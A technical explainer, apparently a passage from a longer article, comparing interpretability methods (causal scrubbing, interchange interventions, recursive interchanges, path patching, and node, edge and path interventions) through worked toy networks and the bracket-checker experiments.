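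Rounding H's values would produce more matches, but it changes the claim. If H records the share only to the nearest tenth, 0.46 and 0.54 must be interchangeable, and a network that uses the exact share will fail. Resampling only the residual from a predicted activation avoids this, but it requires a formula for the activation, which goes well beyond saying which feature the activation represents.

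The problem remains in networks designed to be easy to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains small language models with mostly zero weights. In one model, the size of an activation tracks how deeply a list is nested in brackets. The model averages this signal over the context, so in a very long nested list the average becomes too small and the model closes the list with one bracket instead of two. If H recorded only "nested" or "flat" at that average, causal scrubbing could swap a short nested list with a very long one, which could expose the error. If H recorded the exact average, few lists would match. The paper evaluates its circuits with mean ablation, but concludes that full confidence in them will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

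Redwood has also experimented with a more general version in which a hypothesis assigns weights to swaps. For example, a sequence with a share of 0.50 might often take its replacement from sequences at 0.49 or 0.51, but rarely from one at 0.30. Small changes to the weights give slightly different hypotheses, so one could search for a good hypothesis by gradient descent.

Lemma 1 would no longer hold exactly, because H's values could shift a little at each draw, and these shifts could add up over several layers. Unless the weights are balanced, some inputs would also be drawn more often than they appear in the dataset. Redwood had not settled how to combine two weighted hypotheses, since several rules are possible and there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

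## How inputs are drawn for the parts said not to matter

A hypothesis puts no conditions on unimportant nodes, so causal scrubbing can take their activations from any input in the dataset. The procedure must also specify how many different inputs to use. Redwood Research gives the example of a network where R and S feed an important node V, X and Y feed another important node Z, and R, S, X and Y are all unimportant. The activations could come from one random input for all four nodes, from one for R and S and another for X and Y, or from a separate one for each node.

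### What each choice claims

Redwood considers all three experiments reasonable, but they test slightly different hypotheses. Using one input for all four nodes preserves the relations their activations have in an ordinary run and breaks only their link to the important parts of the network. Using one input per pair also tests the claim that the network doesn't rely on any relation between what reaches V and what reaches Z. Using four inputs tests the claim that no relation among the four matters.

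Suppose every input includes a number t, which is 1 or −1 equally often and has nothing to do with the task. V and Z each add up what they receive, and the output adds V and Z, so the unimportant nodes contribute R + S + X + Y to the output. In an ordinary run of either network below, this total is always 0.

| Network | One input for all four | One input per pair | One input per node |
|---|---|---|---|
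| R = t, S = −t, X = t, Y = −t | 0 | 0 | −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 |
| R = t, S = t, X = −t, Y = −t | 0 | −4, 0 or 4 | −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 |

In the first network, R cancels S and X cancels Y, so the total stays at 0 as long as the two parts in each pair share an input. In the second, R and S together cancel X and Y, so the total is only sure to stay at 0 if all four parts share an input.

Separate draws can pick the same input, so they allow every combination of inputs that a shared draw allows, as well as others. Redwood therefore counts a hypothesis with more separate draws as more specific.

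### The default in the original code

Each time Redwood's code computes an important node, it draws one random input and reads the values of all that node's unimportant parents from an ordinary run on that input. Each value is therefore a natural activation, one that some single input produces in an undisturbed run. R and S are also natural as a pair, because both values come from the same input. In the bracket checker, Chan and colleagues used one input for all the unimportant parents of the final layer, which included all three feed-forward blocks, the first attention layer and one head from the second.

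The main objection to sampling a separate input for each unimportant node is that the result would depend on how the researcher divided the network into nodes. A researcher can represent an attention layer with 12 heads as one node or as 12 without changing the network. With separate sampling, the layer would get one input in the first graph and 12 in the second, so the same hypothesis could get two different scores. Redwood Research gives this as its reason for making a node's unimportant parents share one input.

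The authors also don't intend such a strong claim. They want the inputs to the tree to be "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations in the training data, though they are not sure which ones matter. If every draw were separate by default, researchers would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together to keep the network's loss from becoming very high.

Redwood had other reasons for not sharing one input across the whole network. In its proposed contest with an adversary, it wanted either side to be able to ask for certain terms to come from the same input, which has an effect only if their inputs are drawn separately by default. Separate draws can also make it easier to work out which inputs are correlated. But a hypothesis may still require one shared input throughout.

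A researcher can use the graph to specify whether X and Y share an input. To make them share one, Redwood merges X and Y into one node, merges the nodes upstream of them in the same way, and adds matching nodes with a constant value to H. Only one path then leads from the input to the merged node, so the usual recursion draws a single input for X and Y. If the researcher leaves them unmerged, their inputs are drawn separately.

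The default removes only some of the dependence on the graph. Splitting R into two nodes has no effect, because both nodes still feed V and share its random input. But splitting V gives R and S different inputs if one half of V takes input from R, the other takes input from S, and H includes both halves.

### One input for every unimportant path

Path patching uses the same other input, x_c, for every unimportant path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give four arguments for this. One is that reusing repeated values saves computation, and the other three concern terms that belong together.

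Suppose a researcher rewrites an unimportant node as the sum of two new nodes, which together should be as unimportant as the original. If both new nodes are computed on the same input x_c, they add up to the original node's activation on x_c, so the rewrite cannot affect the result. If each is computed on a different input, their sum may be a value that the original node never takes.

Two paths can also cancel each other. Suppose the output is f₀(x) + x, and f₀(x) is about −x on the whole dataset, perhaps because f₀ has learned to remove something harmful. On x = 3, the output is 0. Taking only the direct x from another input, 5, gives 2, and taking only f₀ from 5 gives −2, so each path looks important when tested alone. Taking both from 5 gives 0, so the two paths are unimportant as a pair. But if they came from different inputs, with f₀ from 5 and the direct x from 8, they would no longer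 cancel and the output would be 3. The paths may not cancel on other data, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues restrict their claims to the dataset they test.

The remaining argument concerns ensembles of components that do the same job. Suppose f₀, f₁ and f₂ all compute the same function f, and V takes their mean. Residual networks often work roughly like this, and dropout, a training method that randomly switches components off, encourages it. If the components share an input, V is f(x_c), a normal value. If each component gets a separate input, V is the mean of three values that may differ. When f is always 1 or −1, V could then be 1/3, which later nodes have never received and may handle in unusual ways.

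These arguments seem convincing against one draw per node, but they have less force against Redwood's default. In each example the terms feed the same node, so the default would also give them one input. The two methods differ when unimportant paths lead into different important nodes. In the two-layer network, suppose that only the path that skips f₀ and goes through f₁ matters, and that its input stays fixed at the base input x_r. Path patching uses x_c for the other three paths, while the scrubbing default draws a further input, x_d, for the final sum:

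f₁(f₀(x_c) + x_r) + f₀(x_d) + x_d

The second network in the table shows how this can change the result. Under path patching, the four nodes would appear unimportant because they cancel when they share an input. Under Redwood's default they would not, because the total would vary between −4 and 4. Path patching gives the right answer if a researcher only wants to know whether those paths affect the output as a group. But if the goal is to explain what V and Z each do, it seems better for the test to reveal the cancellation, since it is part of how the network works.

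### A second version of the algorithm

Geiger and colleagues restate causal scrubbing as Algorithm 1 of their paper, but it treats unimportant nodes differently. The relevant lines of the two versions, simplified and with matching names, are:

```
Original code
    r = random input
    for each unimportant parent P:
        activation[P] = P's value in an ordinary run on r

Algorithm 1
    for each unimportant parent P:
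        s = random input
        activation[P] = scrub(P, s)
```

In Algorithm 1, the random draw is inside the loop, so each unimportant parent gets its own input. The last line calls the function again on that parent instead of reading its value from an ordinary run. That call draws new inputs for the parent's own parents, and so on back to the input. As written in the paper, the loop covers every node without an important connection to the current one, including the current node itself. The function would then never finish, so the loop must be limited to parents.

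The two versions' other steps correspond. Both return the current input at the input node and finish by computing a node from its replaced parents. They arrange the matching for important parents differently, but those parents can get the same inputs in either version.

The change to unimportant nodes can alter the result. In the four-node graph, let the input A be a nonzero number p that is positive half the time. B outputs p, C multiplies B's output by p, and D outputs yes if B and C are both positive. In an ordinary run, C is p², which is always positive, so D's output depends only on whether B is positive. A hypothesis that includes B and leaves out C is therefore correct.

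The original code reads C from an ordinary run on a random input. C is positive for any input (for example, 16 when the input is 4), so D always gives the right answer. Algorithm 1 instead draws separate inputs for C's two parents. If B receives −2 and the direct connection from A supplies 4, C is −8, a value that no single input could produce. The two inputs have different signs half the time, and D then outputs no, which is wrong if the base input is positive. Accuracy therefore falls to 75%, although the hypothesis is true.

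If we rewrite the same network's graph so that C computes p² directly from A, without using B, Algorithm 1 has only one parent of C to sample an input for, and accuracy returns to 100%. Redwood wanted to avoid this dependence on the graph. Its version with constant nodes also resamples inputs upstream of unimportant nodes, but only after merging those nodes into a single path, where resampling cannot mix inputs.

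Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as intervening on every connection in the network. Algorithm 1 does this, but the original code does not intervene on anything upstream of an unimportant parent, so scores from the two versions are not generally comparable.

### When separate draws make a hypothesis look better

If a researcher checked each swap individually, more separate draws could only make the test stricter. But causal scrubbing reports an average score, and separate draws can improve the average by reducing noise. For two terms U and W, the variance of their sum is

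Var(U + W) = Var(U) + Var(W) + 2 Cov(U, W)

The covariance, Cov(U, W), measures how much U and W vary together. Taking U and W from independent inputs leaves their variances unchanged but makes the covariance zero. If U and W are always equal when computed from the same input, taking them from independent inputs reduces the variance of their sum from 4 Var(U) to 2 Var(U).

For example, suppose both terms are 1 half the time and both are −1 the other half. Their sum is 2 or −2, and its average square is 4. With separate draws, the sum is 0 half the time and 2 or −2 a quarter of the time each, so its average square is 2. If this sum is pure noise in the network's answer and the score is squared error, separate draws halve the error it adds. When the terms cancel, as in the table above, their covariance is negative and separate draws increase the noise.

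Redwood's example is a small model in which one neuron represents two independent features, x₁ and x₂. Written out, the model's output is

c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂ + e

where c, d and e are constants. The first two terms are useful, and the third is interference from storing both features in one neuron. If the hypothesis leaves out the interference, causal scrubbing takes it from a random input. The errors then fall on different examples, but their average cost stays about the same, so the score is roughly right. This works as long as no other part of the model compensates for the interference.

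Chan and colleagues then rewrite the interference as cd·x₁x₂ + cd·x₁x₂. The features have mean zero and variance 1, so the variance of the interference is 4c²d². If the two halves are computed on separate inputs, the variance falls to 2c²d². The scrubbed model then makes smaller errors than the real one, so the hypothesis can leave out something that helps the real model and still get the expected score.

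The default prevents the simplest form of this trick, because two halves that feed the same node share an input. But one could attach one half to c²x₁² and the other to d²x₂², and treat the two sums as separate important nodes, so that the default would draw a separate input for each half. If the term is split into k equal parts with separately drawn inputs, the variance of its total falls to 1/k of its original value. With enough parts, the total would be close to its average, and resampling would be nearly the same as mean ablation, which Redwood had rejected.

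Separate draws can also understate the importance of an ensemble. In the example with three copies of f, suppose f is 1 or −1 equally often and the hypothesis is, wrongly, that all three copies are unimportant. The average squared change in V is 2 with one shared input but 4/3 with three separate inputs, so the same mistake looks less serious with separate inputs.

Redwood cites an experiment on the bracket checker as a real case of this problem. One head in the last layer detects positions from which more than half of the remaining brackets are open, which never occur in a balanced sequence. The hypothesis allowed the head's input at each position to come from a different sequence, provided that the result of this test at that position was the same. That input is a sum of five terms: the embedding (the initial representation of the bracket) and the outputs of the first two attention layers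 and the first two feed-forward blocks. The researchers tried three ways of drawing these terms and scored each on a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is its loss with the labels shuffled.

| How the five terms at a position are drawn | Score |
|---|---|
| All five from one matching input | 77% |
| Embedding and second attention layer from a random input, the other three together from a matching input | 81% |
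| Embedding and second attention layer from a random input, the other three each from its own matching input | 84% |

A more specific hypothesis usually gets a lower score, but here the scores rose. Some sequences pass the test at a position yet still give the head evidence there that the brackets don't balance. Strong false evidence at one position can make the head treat the whole sequence as unbalanced, and a sequence has up to 40 positions. If each draw had a 2% chance of producing such strong false evidence, it would occur at least once in about 55% of 40-bracket sequences, and at 1% per draw, in about 33%. Mixing terms from different sequences weakens the false evidence, so fewer positions have this effect.

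The researchers concluded that the higher scores were not legitimate. Both more specific hypotheses also allow all five terms to come from one matching input, and that test gives 77%. An adversary who could demand shared draws would therefore remove the apparent improvement.

The same experiments also show why Redwood draws unimportant terms separately at different positions. When the researchers gave the second attention layer one random input across all positions, the loss got worse. If they had run only that version, they could not have distinguished the effect of sharing an input across positions from the effect of separating the layer from the other terms. In their other experiments on the bracket checker, whether positions shared an input made very little difference.

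## Interchange interventions with one source, several sources and nested sources

Unlike causal scrubbing, an interchange intervention can also test swaps that should change the output, because the researcher makes the matching swap in H.

### The procedure and its score

Geiger and colleagues define an interchange intervention by a list of source inputs s₁, …, sₖ and a set of nodes for each source, X₁, …, Xₖ. The sets can't overlap or include the input node. In their notation,

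IntInv(L, ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, ⟨X₁, …, Xₖ⟩)

is the list of values that the nodes in X₁ have when L runs on s₁, the nodes in X₂ have when L runs on s₂, and so on. To test a hypothesis with it, a researcher does the following:

1. Run L and H on each source input and record the values at the chosen nodes.
2. Run L on the base input with the chosen nodes fixed at their recorded values, and compute the rest as usual.
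3. Run H on the base input with the partner nodes fixed at the values from H's own source runs.
4. Compare the two outputs.

All the other nodes, including the unimportant ones that causal scrubbing would resample, respond normally. Those downstream of a replaced node may change, and the rest keep their base values. In Jenner and colleagues' version, the researcher can also replace a node of L that has no partner in H. Replacing it changes nothing in H, so under the hypothesis L's output should stay the same.

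Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the probability that the two outputs agree, for an intervention i drawn from some distribution P:

IIA = Pr(output of L_i = output of H_ω(i)), with i drawn from P

Suppose the network L that adds three numbers sums the last two first, but H sums the first two first. The base input is (a, b, c) and the source is (a′, b′, c′). Replacing the base's partial sum with the source's makes L output a + b′ + c′ and H output a′ + b′ + c. These are equal only if a − c = a′ − c′. If every number is a random digit from 0 to 9, the network's IIA under this hypothesis is 6.7%, even though it always adds correctly. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* recommends IIA because it can expose this kind of mismatch, which ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal.

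The choice of P also affects the score. Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base input always serves as its own source. If half the interventions in the addition test were of that kind, the IIA would rise to about 53% with no change to the network or the hypothesis.

Step 4 compares only outputs because comparing the intermediate nodes would require a dictionary between activations and H's values. An IIA of 100% therefore doesn't prove that H is a causal abstraction of L. Jenner and colleagues mention one exception, for hypotheses with a single intermediate node, based on an earlier result by Geiger's group.

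IIA is one of several possible scores. Geiger and colleagues allow any measure of distance between outputs in place of checking whether they are equal, and cite earlier work that uses the largest distance over all interventions instead of an average. Using the largest distance resembles the worst-case form of causal scrubbing that Shlegeris suggested.

### Two pairs of shapes

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. In H, node Y₁ computes whether the first pair matches, Y₂ computes whether the second pair matches, and the output Z computes whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

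L is a small network with weights that the researchers set by hand. Each shape is a pair of numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. Four neurons in the first layer measure how far apart the first two shapes are, and four more do the same for the last two. Let u and v be these two distances, found by adding up the absolute differences between the numbers. The later layers then compute a score for the answer False:

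F = |u − v| − 0.999999(u + v)

The score for True is a constant just above zero. If exactly one pair matches, F is slightly positive and the network answers False. F is zero if both pairs match and negative if neither does, so the network answers True in both cases. This follows the code in Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a notebook that accompanies the paper. The paper swaps the labels of the two output neurons, which would reverse every answer.

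The hypothesis matches Y₁ with the first four neurons and Y₂ with the other four. With a single source input, there are two ways to replace one node:

| Run | u | v | F | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | 0 | 1.617 | 0.0000016 | False | False |
| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | 1.581 | 0 | 0.0000016 | False | False |
| Base, with Y₂ from the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | True | True |
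| Base, with Y₁ from the source | 1.581 | 1.617 | −3.162 | True | True |

The network answers False on both inputs, but either swap changes its answer to True, as it does in H.

A double-source intervention replaces the values of both nodes, each from its own source. For example, suppose the base is four pentagons, Y₁ comes from (triangle, triangle, square, square), and Y₂ comes from (pentagon, square, pentagon, triangle). All three inputs give True in ordinary runs, but after the swaps u is 0 and v is 1.304, so L outputs False. In H, Y₁ is True and Y₂ is False, so H also outputs False.

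With three choices for each of four shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. A single-source intervention needs a base and a source, which gives (3⁴)² = 6,561 combinations for each choice of node. A double-source intervention needs a base and two sources, which gives (3⁴)³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues checked in code that L and H agree on these interventions, and the two agree on all 2,048 interventions sampled in the notebook.

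The large counts make this agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. The first four neurons take input only from the first pair of shapes, and the other four only from the second pair. Replacing Y₂ therefore has the same effect on the output as replacing the last two shapes in the input. Each group of four responds only to the difference between its two shapes, so it has 7 possible patterns: one shared by all matching pairs and one for each of the 6 ordered mismatches. The 531,441 double-source interventions therefore produce only 7 × 7 = 49 different combinations of first-layer activations, all of which also occur in ordinary runs. Because the network answers all 81 inputs correctly, it must pass every one of these interventions. In a trained network, any first-layer neuron may take input from all four shapes, so a swap can create a combination of activations that no ordinary run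 produces.

A wrong hypothesis can fail even on the handmade network. If H matched Y₁ with the last four neurons and Y₂ with the first four, L and H would agree on 41/81 of the single-source interventions (about 51%). With only two possible answers, a wrong hypothesis can be right about half the time by chance, so an IIA of 51% here is no better than an IIA of 6.7% in the addition test.

### Replacing several nodes at once

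Early papers on interchange interventions changed only one node of H at a time. Jenner and colleagues looked for a case in which this would not be enough, and found one with five intermediate nodes. In L, all five make the same check on a number x, and the output follows the majority. H gives four of the nodes different jobs:

| Node | In L | In H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 | x ≥ 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 | x ≤ 10 |
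| 5 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 |
| Output | yes if at least 3 nodes are yes | yes if at least 4 nodes are yes |

The hypothesis is wrong about nodes 1 to 4 and about the output, but no swap of a single node reveals it. Let b be the base input and s the source. In L, the four nodes that still depend on b outvote the replaced one, so the output is yes exactly when 5 ≤ b ≤ 10. If the swap replaces node 1 or node 2, H outputs yes when

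(s ≥ 5) + (b ≥ 5) + 2(b ≤ 10) + (5 ≤ b ≤ 10) ≥ 4

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For a swap of node 3 or node 4, the condition is

2(b ≥ 5) + (s ≤ 10) + (b ≤ 10) + (5 ≤ b ≤ 10) ≥ 4

and for node 5 it is

2(b ≥ 5) + 2(b ≤ 10) + (5 ≤ s ≤ 10) ≥ 4.

If b is between 5 and 10, the terms that depend on b add up to at least 4 in all three cases, so H outputs yes whatever the source is. If b is outside that range, an ordinary run of H has two yes nodes. One swap can raise this to three at most, so H outputs no. L and H therefore agree on every one-node interchange.

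Replacing nodes 1 and 2 together shows that the hypothesis is wrong. With input 7 as the base and input 1 as the source for both nodes, L still outputs yes because of its three remaining copies. In H, nodes 1 and 2 become no, which leaves three yes nodes, so H outputs no.

This intervention changes two nodes using only one source, but other pairs of nodes need two sources. With 7 as the base, taking node 1's value from source 1 and node 3's value from source 18 also leaves H with three yes nodes, while L still outputs yes. No single source could give both nodes the value no in H, because no number is both below 5 and above 10.

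Using more sources doesn't always lower the score, though. Suppose x is equally likely to be 1, 7 or 18, and each intervention replaces a random pair of nodes. The IIA is 84% if the two nodes share a source and 89% if each has its own. Most failures require two nodes to change in the same direction, which is more likely when both values come from the same input.

Some errors show up only in interventions with several sources, and replacing more nodes from a single source does not reveal them. Suppose x is 0, 1 or 2, nodes P, Q and R each pass on x, and L outputs yes if all three values are different and no otherwise. In ordinary runs the three values are the same, so L outputs no. Let H have the same three nodes but always output no. An intervention with one source combines at most two values of x, so L and H both output no. But if the base input is 0, and P takes its value from a source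 input of 1 and Q from a source input of 2, the three values differ, so L outputs yes while H still outputs no.

Causal scrubbing also rejects the hypothesis about the five nodes. With the same three inputs (1, 7 and 18) and 7 as the base, nodes 1 and 2 can each get 7 or 18, nodes 3 and 4 can each get 1 or 7, and node 5 always gets 7. L outputs yes only if at least two of the first four nodes get 7, which happens in 11 of the 16 combinations. L still outputs no for bases 1 and 18, so its share of yes outputs falls from 16/48 to 11/48.

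### Nested sources

So far, each replacement value has come from a run without interventions. Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, in which the source runs can also contain interventions. An ordinary interchange intervention has depth 0. At depth m + 1, each source sⱼ is paired with an intervention iⱼ of depth m. The experimenter runs L on sⱼ with iⱼ in place and records the values of the nodes in Xⱼ. An inner intervention can be empty, so one recursive intervention can use source runs both with and without interventions.

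In the sign-checking network, B is p, C is B times q, and D checks that B and C are both positive. One mixture in its tree gave D a B from (4, −5) and a C that combined B from (−2, 3) with q from (−7, −1). A recursive interchange can produce this mixture in the original graph. It first runs L on (−7, −1) with B fixed at −2, its value on (−2, 3), which makes C equal to −2 × −1 = 2. It then runs L on any base input with B fixed at 4 and C fixed at 2. D outputs yes, as it did in the tree.

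Path patching is another case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find which attention heads in GPT-2 affect one another directly. They choose a sender head and one or more receivers, such as the inputs to later heads, and make four passes through the model:

1. Run the model on a new input and record the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original input and record the outputs of all the heads.
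3. Run it on the original input again with the sender's output from the new input and every other head frozen at its original output. Record the values that reach the receivers.
4. Run it on the original input once more with only the receivers fixed, at the values from the third pass.

The third pass is an ordinary interchange intervention, and the fourth uses its result, so the whole procedure is a recursive interchange of depth 1. Freezing the other heads blocks every path through another head from the sender to a receiver. The feed-forward blocks are not frozen, so a "direct" path can still pass through them.

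The two-layer network of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues needs no freezing, because only one route leads from f₀ to f₁. As before, f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it. To patch the path from f₀ to f₁ on the base input 1 with the source input 2, we first run the network on 1 with f₀ fixed at 4, its value on 2. This makes f₁ equal to (4 + 1)² = 25. We then run the network on 1 again with only f₁ fixed, at 25. f₀ and the input still add f₀(1) + 1 = 3 to the output, so the output is 25 + 3 = 28, the same as when x₃ is changed to 2 in the tree.

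Path patching therefore doesn't require building the tree. *Observable Propagation* (2023) avoids the compute-intensive Treeify step by changing the model's hidden states directly. Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene*, a guide to a library for interventions, covers path patching as well as parallel and serial interventions on several sources. Parallel mode inserts activations from each source directly into the base run, while serial mode first uses one source to change another source's run and then inserts the result into the base run.

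### Every mixture in the tree is a nested interchange

Nested sources can in fact reproduce everything that treeification makes possible. Assume that L has a single input node, A, as in causal scrubbing.

**Claim.** For any assignment of inputs to the input copies in L's tree, some recursive interchange intervention on L, with a suitable base input, gives the same output as the tree.

The proof shows, by induction up the tree, that every copy of a node N has the same value as N does in some run of L, possibly one with nested interventions.

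The lowest copies receive only the input. When L is run with no intervention, on the input that the tree assigns to such a copy, N takes that copy's value.

For a copy of N higher in the tree, we assume the result holds for the copies of its parents P₁, …, Pₖ, excluding A. We fix each of these parents in L at the value its copy has in the tree. By assumption, each value comes from some run of L, so this is a recursive interchange intervention. If A is also a parent of N, we run L on the input assigned to the copy of A that feeds this copy of N; otherwise, we can use any input. N then receives the same values as its copy and applies the same function, so it produces the same value.

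This works even when P₁ is upstream of P₂. Fixing P₁ would normally change P₂, but the intervention sets P₂ to its own value. The claim follows by repeating this step until we reach the output node.

For example, give the tree of the two-layer network the inputs x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4. It computes

f₁(f₀(4) + 3) + f₀(2) + 1 = 11² + 4 + 1 = 126.

The construction in the proof would fix the two parents of the final sum. A slightly shorter set of runs on the original graph gives the same output:

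| Input | Fixed nodes | Result to use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | f₀ = 8 |
| 3 | f₀ = 8 | f₁ = 121 |
| 2 | none | f₀ = 4 |
| 1 | f₀ = 4, f₁ = 121 | output = 126 |

Conversely, a treeified graph can reproduce the output of any recursive interchange intervention if we choose its inputs correctly. To find these inputs, we trace each path backwards from the output. At a fixed node, we move to the run that supplied its value, and at any other node we stay in the same run. Each path ends at the input of some run, and we assign that input to the path's copy of the input node in the tree. Treeified graphs and recursive interchange interventions can therefore produce exactly the same outputs.

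When Jenner and colleagues describe treeification as making causal scrubbing stricter, they are comparing it with non-recursive interchange interventions, whose sources are undisturbed. A false hypothesis can pass every non-recursive interchange but fail on a mixture that needs nesting. Jenner and colleagues suggest that checking for full causal abstraction on treeified graphs could give a particularly strict test. By the equivalence above, nested interchanges on the original graph could supply the mixtures for such a test.

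Nesting doesn't avoid the extra computation that the tree requires, because the construction in the proof may need a separate run for every copy of a node.

Nested values can also be missing from the dictionary that Geiger and colleagues build from ordinary runs. In the earlier network, C is always p² in ordinary runs, but mixing two inputs could make C equal to −8. No ordinary run shows which value of H should correspond to −8. The researcher can still make the same nested swap in H and compare the outputs, since that comparison doesn't use the dictionary.

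### Causal scrubbing as a three-variable model

Because causal scrubbing never intervenes on H, Geiger and colleagues don't fit it into their framework as a comparison between L and H. Instead, they compare L with a different high-level model, H*, which has three variables:

- X is the input.
- Z is 0 if nobody has intervened on the network and 1 if somebody has.
- Y is the output. It equals L's ordinary output if Z is 0, and the behaviour that the hypothesis is meant to explain if Z is 1.

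Every intervention that the scrubbing algorithm makes translates to setting Z to 1. The score is the share of runs in which L and H* give the same output. If the behaviour being tested is L's ordinary output, H* gives the same output whether Z is 0 or 1, so the score measures how often L's output stays the same under scrubbing.

This puts causal scrubbing alongside other ablation methods, for which Geiger and colleagues use similar three-variable models. But H* leaves out the content of the hypothesis. In the sign-checking network, one hypothesis was that only the sign of p matters at B, and another was that only the parity of p matters there. Both have the same H*. They can get different scores because they allow different swaps, but H* doesn't show that either hypothesis is about B, or what B is supposed to compute.

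The scores aren't quite equivalent either, although Geiger and colleagues describe them that way. Causal scrubbing compares average performance before and after the swaps, so errors can cancel, as Jenner and colleagues point out. Suppose a network gets one of two inputs right, and scrubbing reverses its answer on both. Its accuracy stays at 50%, so causal scrubbing measures no loss. But the three-variable score is zero if H* reproduces L's ordinary outputs, because both outputs have changed.

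Each scrubbed run is equivalent to a recursive interchange on L. When H and L have the same type of output, the researcher can make the same nested swap in H for the nodes that H includes. By design, this swap leaves H's output unchanged. Causal scrubbing can then be described as a recursive interchange test that still includes H's own nodes in the comparison but uses only interventions that should not affect the output.

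## Testing claims about nodes, edges and paths

In the four-node graph, the statement that B matters could mean three things. D's output might change when every later node receives a new value of B. B might matter to D directly, through the edge that joins them. Or it might matter to D through C. Let B(x) be B's value on the base input x, and B(s) its value on the source input s. C(b, x) is what C computes from b and x, and D(b, c) is what D computes from b and c. The ordinary output is then D(B(x), C(B(x), x)), and each claim has its own experiment to compare with it:

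| Where B changes | Output |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | D(B(s), C(B(s), x)) |
| At D only | D(B(s), C(B(x), x)) |
| At C only | D(B(x), C(B(s), x)) |

In the sign-checking network, B is p, C is B times q, and D checks that both are positive. Three pairs of inputs give these outputs:

| Base | Source | Ordinary run | B changes everywhere | At D only | At C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 3) | (4, −5) | no | yes | no | no |
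| (−2, −3) | (4, −5) | no | no | yes | no |
| (4, 3) | (−2, 3) | yes | no | no | no |

On the base input (−2, 3), changing B changes D's output only if the change reaches D by both routes, because D needs both B and C to be positive. On (−2, −3), changing B everywhere makes B positive but C negative, so D's output stays no. Changing B at D alone gives D two positive values, 4 and 6, so the output becomes yes. A test that only replaces whole nodes would miss D's direct dependence on B for (−2, −3), and a test that only changes one edge at a time would miss the effect of B for (−2, 3).

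For the same reason, one can't always say how much of an effect belongs to each route. Statisticians face this problem in mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect among the routes it takes. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) gives the example of HIV drugs, whose benefit depends on both their chemistry and whether patients keep taking them. The paper defines a direct and an indirect effect that add up to the total. Applied to B, the indirect effect is the change in output when B changes at C only, and the direct effect is the rest of the total. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the total effect on (−2, 3) is 1, of which 0 is indirect and 1 is direct. Changing B at D first and assigning the remainder to C would reverse the split. The effect assigned to one edge therefore depends on the values the other edges carried when it was measured.

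### Changing one route at a time

An interchange intervention with several sources can test the direct edge from B to D. The researcher sets B to its value on the source input and holds C at its value on the base input, which therefore serves as C's source. Holding C fixed stops it from responding to the new B. In the sign-checking network with base (−2, −3) and source (4, −5), the researcher sets B to 4 and C to 6, then makes the same replacements in H and compares the two outputs.

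Testing the route through C takes one more step, because C's new value must come from a run in which B has already changed. In this procedure, called a recursive interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the base input with B replaced, records C, and then runs it on the base input again with only C fixed at the recorded value.

With one base input and one source input, there are eight ways to decide which of the three paths carry the source:

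| Paths that carry the source input | How to do it in the original graph |
|---|---|
| None | Run the base input |
| All three | Run the source input |
| A-B-D and A-B-C-D | Replace B |
| A-B-C-D and A-C-D | Replace C |
| A-B-D only | Replace B and hold C at its base value |
| A-C-D only | Run the source input with B from the base |
| A-B-C-D only | Nested runs |
| A-B-D and A-C-D | Nested runs |

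Ordinary interchanges cover six of the eight. In both of the others, A-B-C-D carries a different input from the two remaining paths.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call sets of paths strictly more expressive than sets of nodes, and the same graph shows why. If a researcher can only declare B, C, both or neither unimportant, and takes the values of all unimportant nodes from one other input, the network can run in only four of these eight ways, whereas a list of unimportant paths can produce all eight. However, a list of paths does not specify what information they carry. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that interchange interventions act on nodes but are more detailed in this respect, because the researcher states what a node represents and uses that to predict a changed output. In path patching, the researcher changes only the paths that should not matter and expects the output to stay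 the same.

### Node, edge and path interventions

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives a general account of these differences. It orders interventions by how finely they divide a node's influence. A node intervention sets a node to one value for everything that depends on it. An edge intervention can send a different value along each outgoing edge. A path intervention can send a different value along each path that starts at the node.

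Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen use smoking to illustrate an edge intervention. If smoking affected the heart only through nicotine, switching to nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on the heart as not smoking, but would leave the other effects of smoking in place.

Each kind of intervention includes the simpler ones as special cases. An edge intervention that gives all of a node's edges the same value is a node intervention, and a path intervention that gives the same value to all paths with the same first edge is an edge intervention. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's running example has the same shape as the four-node graph. If A can take two values in this graph, a node intervention on A has two settings. An edge intervention has four, because A has one edge to B and one to C. A path intervention has eight, because three paths lead from A to D.

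Giving each copy of an input in a treeified graph its own value is a path intervention on that input. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen draw edge interventions by "shattering" a node into copies, one for each value it takes. This resembles treeification, but for edges rather than paths.

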